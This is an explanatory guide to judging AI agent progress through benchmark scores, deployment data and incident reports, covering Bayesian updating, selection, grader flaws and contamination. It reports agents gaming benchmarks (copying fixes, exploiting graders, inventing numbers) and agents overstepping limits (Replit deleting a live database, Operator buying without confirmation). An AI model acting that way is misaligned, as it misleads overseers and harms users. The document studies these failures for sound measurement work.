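# Indicators of AI agent progress: how far to trust benchmark scores, deployment claims and incident reports

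## What a forecaster is estimating, and how evidence should change the estimate

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser, a company database or a program that runs code. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind used in chatbots. They can also take actions such as editing a file, sending an email or spending money. Businesses, governments and researchers want to know how soon agents will do real work with little supervision. Forecasters rely mostly on three kinds of public evidence: scores on standard tests, announcements and surveys of agents in use, and reports of agents that went wrong.

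The word "agent" has no widely accepted definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate these systems. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and choice of tools. A program that calls a single tool and a program that works through a long project can both be called agents. So a forecaster who reads that some share of firms "use agents" has to find out what the firms counted as an agent.

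### An agent at work

A traveller asks an airline to move a Thursday flight to Friday morning. An AI customer-service agent reads the message, looks up the booking, checks the fare rules, searches Friday's flights and works out the price difference. It then asks the traveller to confirm, changes the record in the airline's database and sends a new ticket. A human clerk would find these steps easy, but an agent's mistake at an early step, such as reading the wrong fare rule, carries through to everything after it.

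Suppose a researcher wants to know how well agents do this job. She builds an imitation airline with invented customers and bookings, and writes down what the database should contain after an agent handles each request. She now has a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. (τ-bench, a real benchmark, includes very similar airline tasks.) Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines three useful terms. A trial is one attempt at a task. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent did the task. The outcome is the state of the world at the end, which may differ from the agent's account of it. An agent can say it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a grader that reads only the agent's message will pass it.

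The researcher also needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness passes the model's chosen actions to the database and returns the results. As Anthropic points out, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together, so the score applies to the combination. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by benchmark score, runs agents on nine benchmarks through a common harness. According to Lassiter and Bent, it also analyses the logs automatically, because agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores.

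Deployment begins when an organisation gives the agent real customers or staff to serve. Its mistakes can then harm those people, and some of these mistakes end up in incident reports. An incident report records that an AI system, in testing or in use, caused harm or acted against instructions or expectations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known cases. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

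### Four quantities inside "maturity"

Agent maturity means how far people can rely on agents for real work. It has four parts, and much confusion in forecasts comes from treating evidence about one part as evidence about another. Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time under test conditions. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the agent does it, including when conditions vary. Autonomy granted is how much an agent may do before a person checks or approves its work. Adoption is how many people and organisations use agents, and for how much of their work.

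Capability and reliability need separate names, as an invented example of two airline agents shows. Both agents complete 60 of 100 test requests. The first completes the same 60 on every run and always fails the other 40, which all involve group bookings. The second has a 60% chance of success on any request. The airline could start using the first immediately by sending group bookings to a clerk, but it could find no such rule for the second. Rabanser and colleagues make this point about average scores in general, and they break reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on how bad the failures are. In their tests of 15 models, reliability had risen more slowly than accuracy.

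People decide how much autonomy to give an agent, and they can decide differently for the same agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In its example, an agent with a fixed model and set of tools is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. When the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the plan, does the reading and comes back for feedback. The agent's capability is the same in both cases. A weak agent can also be given a lot of autonomy, since one with a narrow, simple job can run all day with nobody watching. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework, also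 separates capability from autonomy in its scales. Its assessment of what an agent can do informs how much autonomy an organisation allows, but does not determine it.

Figures from real use support this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The two groups seem to differ more in their experience with the product than in the product they used. Part of the gap may arise because the default setting requires approval of every action, and people change defaults as they learn them. People who stay for 750 sessions are also presumably those the agent has served well.

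Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th-percentile stretch of uninterrupted work lasted only about 42 minutes. METR's figure is a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, while the Claude Code figure is the agent's own running time. An agent may finish in 20 minutes what takes a person a day, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the overhang, and Anthropic warns that they are not directly comparable. Anthropic also sells the agents that it says could be given more autonomy. Its better argument is that the longest stretches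 grew smoothly between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out. We would expect this pattern if part of the growth came from users trusting the agents more and giving them bigger tasks.

Adoption can run ahead of reliability too. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants that still made many mistakes, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the fact that a person reviews the code before it takes effect. An airline's unattended agent has no such reviewer. The teams surveyed in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) seem to have kept people involved for this reason. 68% of their deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and organisations deliberately gave up capability to keep control. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, so the 68% is a rough guide. The interviews also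 showed that switching to a more capable model can make a working system worse, because the prompts and harness have come to depend on the old model's habits. Some teams therefore keep the old model running beside the new one.

Each kind of evidence bears on some of the four parts and is nearly silent on others.

| Evidence | Capability | Reliability | Autonomy granted | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
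| Benchmark score | Direct | Only if testers repeat runs and vary conditions | Almost none | None |
| Vendor announcement or case study | Some | Weak | Some, if it states who checks the work | Some |
| Survey or usage data | Indirect | Indirect | Good, if it covers approvals and interruptions | Direct |
| Incident report | Shows that an agent could take the action | Shows that a failure is possible; a rate also needs the exposure | Shows what that agent had permission to do | Shows some use, if it happened outside testing |

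Exposure, in the last row, is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Ten wrongly cancelled tickets are an error rate of 1% if the agent handled a thousand requests, but only one in a million if it handled ten million.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

A forecaster needs a claim definite enough to turn out true or false. "Agents are maturing" is too vague, but "this agent is ready for unattended use" works once the forecaster defines it. For the airline's agent, it might mean being able to handle a month of change requests with no person checking and an error rate no higher than the clerks'.

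Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising belief in such a claim. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 30% is 30 chances for against 70 against, or odds of 3 to 7. The rule is then:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, as the University of Dundee's *Updating odds* explains.

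Intelligence analysts tried the method decades ago. Jack Zlotnick, then at the Central Intelligence Agency, described the trials in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, which the agency released in 1994. For each report, the analysts judged only the ratio of how likely it was if war was imminent to how likely it was if not, and they gave no running opinion on whether war was coming. If foreign troops move to a border, and this is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

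Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that an agent is ready for unattended use, and the vendor then announces that it is. The forecaster estimates a 90% chance that the vendor would announce this if the agent were ready, and a 60% chance if it were not, because of pressure from competitors and investors. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise from 3 to 7 to 4.5 to 7, which is a probability of about 39%.

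Suppose the forecaster first learns that the agent passed an independent test, instead of hearing the announcement. A ready agent would pass with probability 0.8 and an unready one with probability 0.2. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 12 to 7 and the estimate rises from 30% to 63%. A forecaster who has both pieces of evidence can multiply their ratios only under certain conditions. The probabilities for each piece of evidence also determine the estimate if the announcement never comes or the agent fails the test.

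| What the forecaster learns | Probability if ready | Probability if not ready | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor announces readiness | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Vendor stays silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Agent passes independent test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 63% |
| Agent fails independent test | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 10% |

The announcement may come with a film, a famous customer and a large percentage, while the test result is one line in a table. These details matter only if they change the two probabilities. Evidence that would have appeared anyway is weak, however impressive its content. Because an announcement was likely either way, its absence would change the estimate more than its arrival did, provided the forecaster has waited past the date when a vendor with a ready product would have announced it.

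A reader can fairly object that the 0.6 is made up, since the estimate depends on it. If vendors of unready agents make such announcements with probability 0.8, the estimate rises only to 33%; if the probability is 0.3, it rises to 56%. Zlotnick reports that analysts had the same dispute, and that the method's defenders replied that people who refuse to write numbers down disagree just as much but hide it. Writing the numbers down does not make them right, but it does show which ones need better evidence. In this case, that evidence would come from the record of vendors who announced readiness before their agents had it.

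A second difficulty is that "not ready" covers both an agent that cannot do the work at all and one that does it well on most days and badly on some. A polished demonstration is very unlikely from the first and quite likely from the second. Early on, when the agent might still be unable to do the work, a demonstration is therefore some evidence that it is ready. Once test results have ruled that possibility out, a further demonstration is nearly as probable from a capable but erratic agent as from a ready one, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Zlotnick describes the same effect in a crisis between two countries. After weeks of threats and alerts, troop movements fit a campaign of pressure almost as well as an invasion, so a report that looks decisive in hindsight barely changed the odds when it came in.

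Evidence also goes out of date. Zlotnick's analysts found that a statement about a government's policy in January was no longer relevant to its policy in February, because governments reconsider. Vendors replace the model inside a product while keeping the name, so a test of the old version is only weak evidence about the new one.

### Selection

Someone usually chose the evidence a forecaster sees, and the forecaster has not yet accounted for that. Selection is the process by which some observations reach the forecaster and others do not. It distorts the estimate when an observation's chance of being seen depends on what it shows.

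Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a clever salesman who wants a customer to buy a closed box that may hold a diamond. The salesman must tell the truth but can leave things out. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the customer takes every such remark at face value, a salesman with enough signs to choose from can lead him to any conclusion. The customer has to consider what the salesman could have mentioned but didn't.

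A vendor has run its agent in 20 pilot projects and describes three successful ones on its website. Each pilot succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent is ready and 0.4 if it is not (these numbers are again invented). If an outsider had drawn the three pilots at random and all had succeeded, the ratio would be (0.9 / 0.4)³, or about 11, and a 30% estimate that the agent is ready would rise to 83%. But the vendor picked them after seeing the results, and even an unready agent has a more than 99% chance of at least three successes in 20 pilots. The ratio is therefore about 1, and the estimate stays at 30%. The stories may all be true, but an outsider would need the results of the other 17 pilots to learn much from them.

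People are bad at making this correction. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports experiments in which a substantial fraction of participants estimated a population's average by averaging only the information in front of them, even though that information was a selected sample.

The direction of the error differs by source. Vendors choose which benchmarks and customers to show, which makes their agents look better than they are. Journalists have little reason to write about an agent that works as intended, so press reports of incidents make agents look worse, while firms have reasons to keep their own failures quiet. The bias in a survey depends on who answers. A forecaster who combines these sources cannot assume that the errors cancel out, because nobody knows whether they are the same size.

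### Leading and lagging indicators

Evidence also differs in when it arrives. Economists who study business cycles sort indicators by timing. A leading indicator usually changes direction before the economy does, a coincident indicator changes with it, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards, confirming what has already happened.

Agents generally show a capability on benchmarks first, often before anyone has bought the product. Firms adopt agents later, after running pilots, connecting them to company systems and settling who is responsible for errors. Adoption statistics come later still. Pan and colleagues gathered their data between April and November 2025, when teams they interviewed were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Their paper appeared at a 2026 machine-learning conference where Rabanser and colleagues presented tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A careful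 survey of deployed agents can therefore be accurate but describe an earlier generation of systems. Incident reports of harm in ordinary use also come only after deployment, but reports of misbehaviour in laboratory tests can give warning before release.

Early indicators tend to be noisy. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, reproduces scores for 108 American economic series from 1947 to 1980. On a smoothness scale from 0 to 100, the leading series averaged 57, the coincident series 87 and the lagging series 85. Leading series also give false signals, turning when the economy does not. A forecaster who watches only benchmarks will learn of progress early, but some of that progress will never reach the workplace. Waiting for adoption statistics reduces such mistakes but makes the forecaster late.

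The comparison with economics is limited because agents based on language models have had one upswing and no completed cycle. Zarnowitz could check each economic series against a run of recessions and recoveries to see how consistently it had led them and how often it had given false signals. Benchmark scores clearly rise before adoption, but nobody has had the chance to measure how long before, or whether the interval is stable. Any fixed lag that a forecaster adds to a benchmark trend is therefore an assumption and needs a wide margin of error.

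## Checking a benchmark score

Forecasters usually see a benchmark result as a single percentage on a leaderboard. That percentage depends not only on the agent but also on many choices by the people who built and ran the test.

The researcher with the imitation airline gives the agent 50 customer requests and limits how much text it may process. A second model plays the customer, because real customers would be slow and expensive. The agent tries each request once, and she divides the number of passes by 50 to get the score. Changing any of these steps could change the score for the same model.

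### Six facts to record

A score means little without six facts: the version of the task set, the harness, the effort setting and budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and who ran the test. The table gives them for two scores that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received on the same day in September 2026. Both come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games that agents must work out without instructions. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

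| Fact | Score of 62.7% | Score of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private games | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private games |
| Harness | Standard: the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep | Provider Adapter: also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories |
| Effort and cost | "Max", $26,098 | "High", $18,817 |
| Attempts | Best of six effort settings | Best of six effort settings |
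| Scoring rule | Efficiency of actions compared with people | Efficiency of actions compared with people |
| Tester | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |

The 37-point gap comes from the harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter at "max" effort, and 54.8% and 99.9% at "high" effort.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for this kind of harness in July. The official harness at the time discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and deleted the oldest messages once the history grew long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, as it does in its own products, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike and because, in ARC Prize's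 view, a truly general system should be able to manage with its own notes. I think both sides have a point. The Standard score is the better one for comparing companies, but someone asking what customers can buy should give more weight to the Provider Adapter score.

Scores from the two harnesses aren't comparable, though many people compared them. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW had printed the comparison too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

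Scores also depend on which tasks are used. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, while the 7.8% is presumably its score on the games that ARC Prize holds back. Smaller differences in the task set are common on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research organisation leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The effect is usually tiny. Without the 16 tasks that Epoch AI omits, GPT-5 Mini's score on one public leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8%. Omitting them could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

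Effort and budget can affect scores a lot or hardly at all, depending on the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at "low" effort and 62.7% at "max". With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at all six effort settings, including "none". Epoch AI limits the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that a model can process. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness, test environment and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It then retested key models and removed the older results from its default chart, where the upgrade would otherwise have looked like progress in the models.

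When a benchmark simulates the customer, the score can also depend on which model plays that role. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues on the retail tasks of τ-bench, in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the customer model. Agents did worse on hard tasks with simulated customers than with real people, and better on moderately difficult ones.

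Extra attempts help some agents much more than others. Of the two airline agents in the previous section, one always completed the same 60 of 100 requests, while the other had a 60% chance on any request. If a request counts as passed when any of five attempts succeeds, the first agent still scores 60%, but the second scores 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Best-of-five scores therefore belong in a separate column from single-attempt scores.

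The same performance can produce very different percentages under different scoring rules. ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be right, because a person who finishes a game inefficiently has solved it but loses marks. Scores can also differ in this way on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. One developer may report the share of tasks that its agent finished completely, and another may report an average with partial credit. If every task has ten parts and an agent completes nine parts of each, it scores 0% under full completion and 90% under partial credit. A reader cannot convert one figure into the other without the results for each task.

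Finally, a company testing its own agent can choose settings that raise its score, and an outside tester can choose settings that lower it. OpenAI tested its own model in its July experiment, so ARC Prize's later runs with the Provider Adapter are better evidence that the harness affects scores. Even an independent tester may not reach a single result, as METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

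### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its designer could have written, and a different selection would have given a different score. The standard error measures how large such differences tend to be:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the agent's true success rate.

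| Score | Tasks | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 500 | 2.0 points | 66% to 74% |
| 70% | 26 | 9.0 points | 52% to 88% |

The agent tested on 26 tasks might succeed barely more than half the time, or it might rarely fail. The simple formula is also a little crude for so few tasks. For 18 passes out of 26 (69%, the closest possible score to 70%), the Wilson interval, a standard correction for small samples, gives a range of roughly 50% to 83%.

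If two agents score 70% and 66% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly 6 points, so the lead could be luck. Usually, though, both agents take the same tasks, and the tester can ignore those on which they agree. Suppose the leader passed 30 tasks that its rival failed, and the rival passed 10 that the leader failed. The lead is still 4 points, but the margin is now only about 2.5, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Readers can make this calculation only if the leaderboard publishes results for each task.

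The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and represent the work the reader cares about. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only 12 Python projects. An agent that knows one project well may pass many of its tasks, so the benchmark may provide less information than 500 unrelated tasks would. Running a short test of 26 tasks ten times reduces the noise from the agent's inconsistency, but it doesn't measure how the agent performs on other tasks.

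An agent's score can vary enough between runs to reorder a leaderboard. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 recorded attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which single-run scores varied by up to 6 points depending on the run chosen.

### Testing the tasks and the grader

More tasks reduce sampling error, but they do nothing about a grader that makes the same mistake on every task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find such mistakes. It rests on two definitions:

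- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark sets out to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader's verdict truly indicates whether the agent succeeded.

In the airline benchmark, a task lacks task validity if an agent can pass it without reading the fare rules, or if no agent can complete it because the flight is missing from the database. If an agent books the right flight but the grader fails it for writing "9am" instead of "09:00", the grading lacks outcome validity.

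Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. Scores were too high or too low by up to 100% in relative terms, enough to turn a true score of 20% into 40% or zero. In absolute terms, string matching inflated scores on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, by 5.2%. Weak tests inflated scores on KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips, by 31 percentage points. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any job.

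The authors chose popular benchmarks, so seven in ten is not an estimate for all benchmarks. But these are the ones that companies quote.

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, had an especially simple flaw. Some of its airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the fare rules do not allow anyone to change. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses, leaving the database as it was. An agent that does nothing at all also leaves the database as it was, and the grader passes it. Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

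Researchers have since found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which leaves 26. A score of about 70% on the remaining tasks is more likely to reflect an agent's ability, but with so few tasks its uncertainty range runs from about 50% to the low 80s. The do-nothing problem also remains in τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor, where an agent that takes no action receives full marks on 23 airline tasks, according to *Veritas* (2026). The correct solution to these tasks changes nothing in the database, and the grader does not check the agent's messages for any particular information.

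An outsider with a benchmark's code can quickly check that an agent that does nothing fails and that the designer's own reference solution passes. *Veritas* ran both checks on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks, and ten more tasks produced no pass-or-fail result. These failures occurred in the researchers' own set-up, so the benchmark may run properly elsewhere. But anyone who had tested an agent in that set-up without running the checks would have counted them as the agent's failures.

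Some benchmarks use people or models as graders, since no program can judge an essay or a research report well. A reader then needs to know how often two graders agree, after allowing for chance. Two graders who each mark 90% of attempts "fail" at random will agree about 82% of the time. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The sample was hand-picked, and some of the benchmarks in it didn't need human judgement, so this isn't a rate for the whole field.

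### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified shows that a benchmark can still have faults after careful preparation. Each task is a problem that a software project has already fixed, and the tests that came with the real fix are used for grading. The agent sees the problem and the code but not the tests, and it passes if its fix passes all of them. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version, with three people checking each task, and kept 500.

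*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of the benchmark. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one task described one mathematical bug, but its tests covered three. Models often fixed only the bug described and so failed the tests.

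The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI examined, though many reports quote it as if it covered the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. OpenAI examined the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the share among the other 362 is probably much lower, but it may not be zero. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the benchmark's overall error rate at 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

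It also matters whether tests reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones. OpenAI mainly found tests that reject correct solutions, but *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having found tests that accept incorrect ones. The benchmark has both problems. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of its tasks with incorrect fixes, and project maintainers have rejected some fixes that passed. OpenAI was unlikely to find many such cases because it examined tasks that its model tended to fail.

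SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark of the same kind, and frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI originally recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit and withdraws that recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

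The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of broken tasks, and 482 by the higher one. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Tests that miss incomplete fixes would explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses about unstated requirements would explain others. So adding or subtracting 30 points for the broken tasks would not correct the score.

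OpenAI has a stake in what these audits find, because a company whose scores have stopped rising would rather blame the test than its model. But OpenAI published its examples and withdrew a benchmark on which scores had been rising fast. Its evidence on contamination also counted against its own models.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test tasks or their answers were in a model's training data. The risk is high for SWE-bench Verified, because the problems and their fixes come from public code that companies use for training. Contamination can raise a model's score without any intent to cheat.

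OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting's name and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

The company then tested for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to try to elicit memorized material. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for certain tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them through its questions, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and then reviewed them by hand.

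This is good evidence that contamination happened at all three companies, but much weaker evidence of how much it raised their scores. A model may remember a fix that it could have written anyway, and a skilled questioner may recover details that the model would not use in an ordinary test. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but it gave no corrected scores. The same check on SWE-bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

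Using private tasks, or tasks written after the model's training ended, reduces the risk. A large gap between an agent's scores on public and private tasks is a warning sign if the two sets are equally difficult. Sol scored 13.3% on public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% elsewhere, which could reflect familiarity with the public games, or those games could be easier. Agents with internet access can also find answers during the test, even if the benchmark was kept out of their training data. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this search-time contamination in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*.

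### When a failure was really a success

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores can understate what agents can do, a possibility that gets less attention than inflated scores. They took 150 recorded attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In each attempt, an agent operated a website or desktop software. Two AI models reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

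The reviewers judged that 15.3% of the failures had been scored wrongly, with a 95% range of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the failures, the agent had done the task but the grader had rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Agent succeeded | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
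| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

In one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. An OSWorld task required agents to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. AssistantBench sends agents to live websites, where broken search engines and CAPTCHAs blocked them. WorkArena grades agents by checking specific records in a business database, and the reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 attempts. But even if 10% of verdicts were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors about 8% of the time.

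If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and the average rates apply, about four of its 40 recorded failures were actually successes and about two came from broken tasks. Counting the four as passes and excluding the two broken tasks gives a corrected score of 64 out of 98, or roughly 65%. A reported score of 20% would rise more, to about 30%, because there are twice as many failures to correct. This assumes every pass was genuine, which Dong and colleagues did not check.

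Sediqin and colleagues re-examined 84 recorded passes from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. For each pass, they checked whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same verdict again, whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent's report of what it had done was true, and whether the result held over five runs. Only 19 passes, or 22.6%, met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes did.

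The other passes were not necessarily false. Inconsistency was the main reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench, and an agent that passes three times in five has still done the task three times. The researchers also rejected a pass if they could not rerun the grader. The two studies' error rates are therefore not directly comparable.

### Benchmarks that can be gamed and scores that were

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks in April 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that they built a program designed to get high scores without doing any of the tasks. It scored 100% or nearly 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the eighth. The general weakness was that the benchmarks did not adequately separate the agent from the software that graded it.

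Wang and colleagues, from the same team, later extended the work to ten benchmarks. They found 219 flaws and obtained near-perfect scores on nine. They also tried to repair four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, and the share of tasks open to gaming fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. After at most three rounds of repairs, the researchers' tool could no longer game any tasks in two of the four, WebArena and OSWorld. A score on the repaired version deserves more trust than one on the original, which is another reason to record the version.

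None of this proves that any company's published score was false. The Berkeley team set out to break the benchmarks, while most agents in ordinary tests are trying to do the tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides gaming into three steps: the test offers a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the score rises as a result. An accusation of gaming needs evidence for all three.

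Records of real attempts show agents stopping at different points. The paper *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt to reproduce a scientific result. The agent came across the answer online but did not use it, so it had a shortcut but did not game the task. On another task, DeepSeek-V3 ran into errors and wrote invented numbers into the program.

IQuest-Coder-V1's published score of 81.4% on SWE-bench was partly gamed. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the project's later history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, or somewhat higher if it could have solved some of those tasks without copying. Epoch AI removes the later history before each test and blocks internet access, so this shortcut would not work in its tests.

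More than one model does this. Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed more than 30% of the runs in one set of tests. Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 recorded attempts on 15 benchmarks. They found evidence that shortcuts existed and were used in about two-thirds of attempts on one benchmark and two-thirds of tasks on another. These are the highest figures in their study, and their definition of a shortcut is broad. In one case, the task description pointed to a published optimal method for sorting, and the agent submitted it and received full marks. Most people would not call that cheating, but we cannot tell from the score whether the agent could have discovered the method.

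The best evidence about a particular score is therefore the full log of the agent's actions, preferably reviewed by someone other than the vendor. If the log is unavailable, the forecaster has to allow for a possible shortcut. The example in the previous section was an independent test that a ready agent passes with probability 0.8 and an unready one with probability 0.2. If there is a 30% chance that a shortcut lets any agent pass, those probabilities become 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2. If instead there are no shortcuts but the grader wrongly fails 15% of the agents that should pass, the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.17, and the ratio stays at 4.

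| Condition of the test | Estimate after a pass, starting from 30% | Estimate after a failure, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 63% | 10% |
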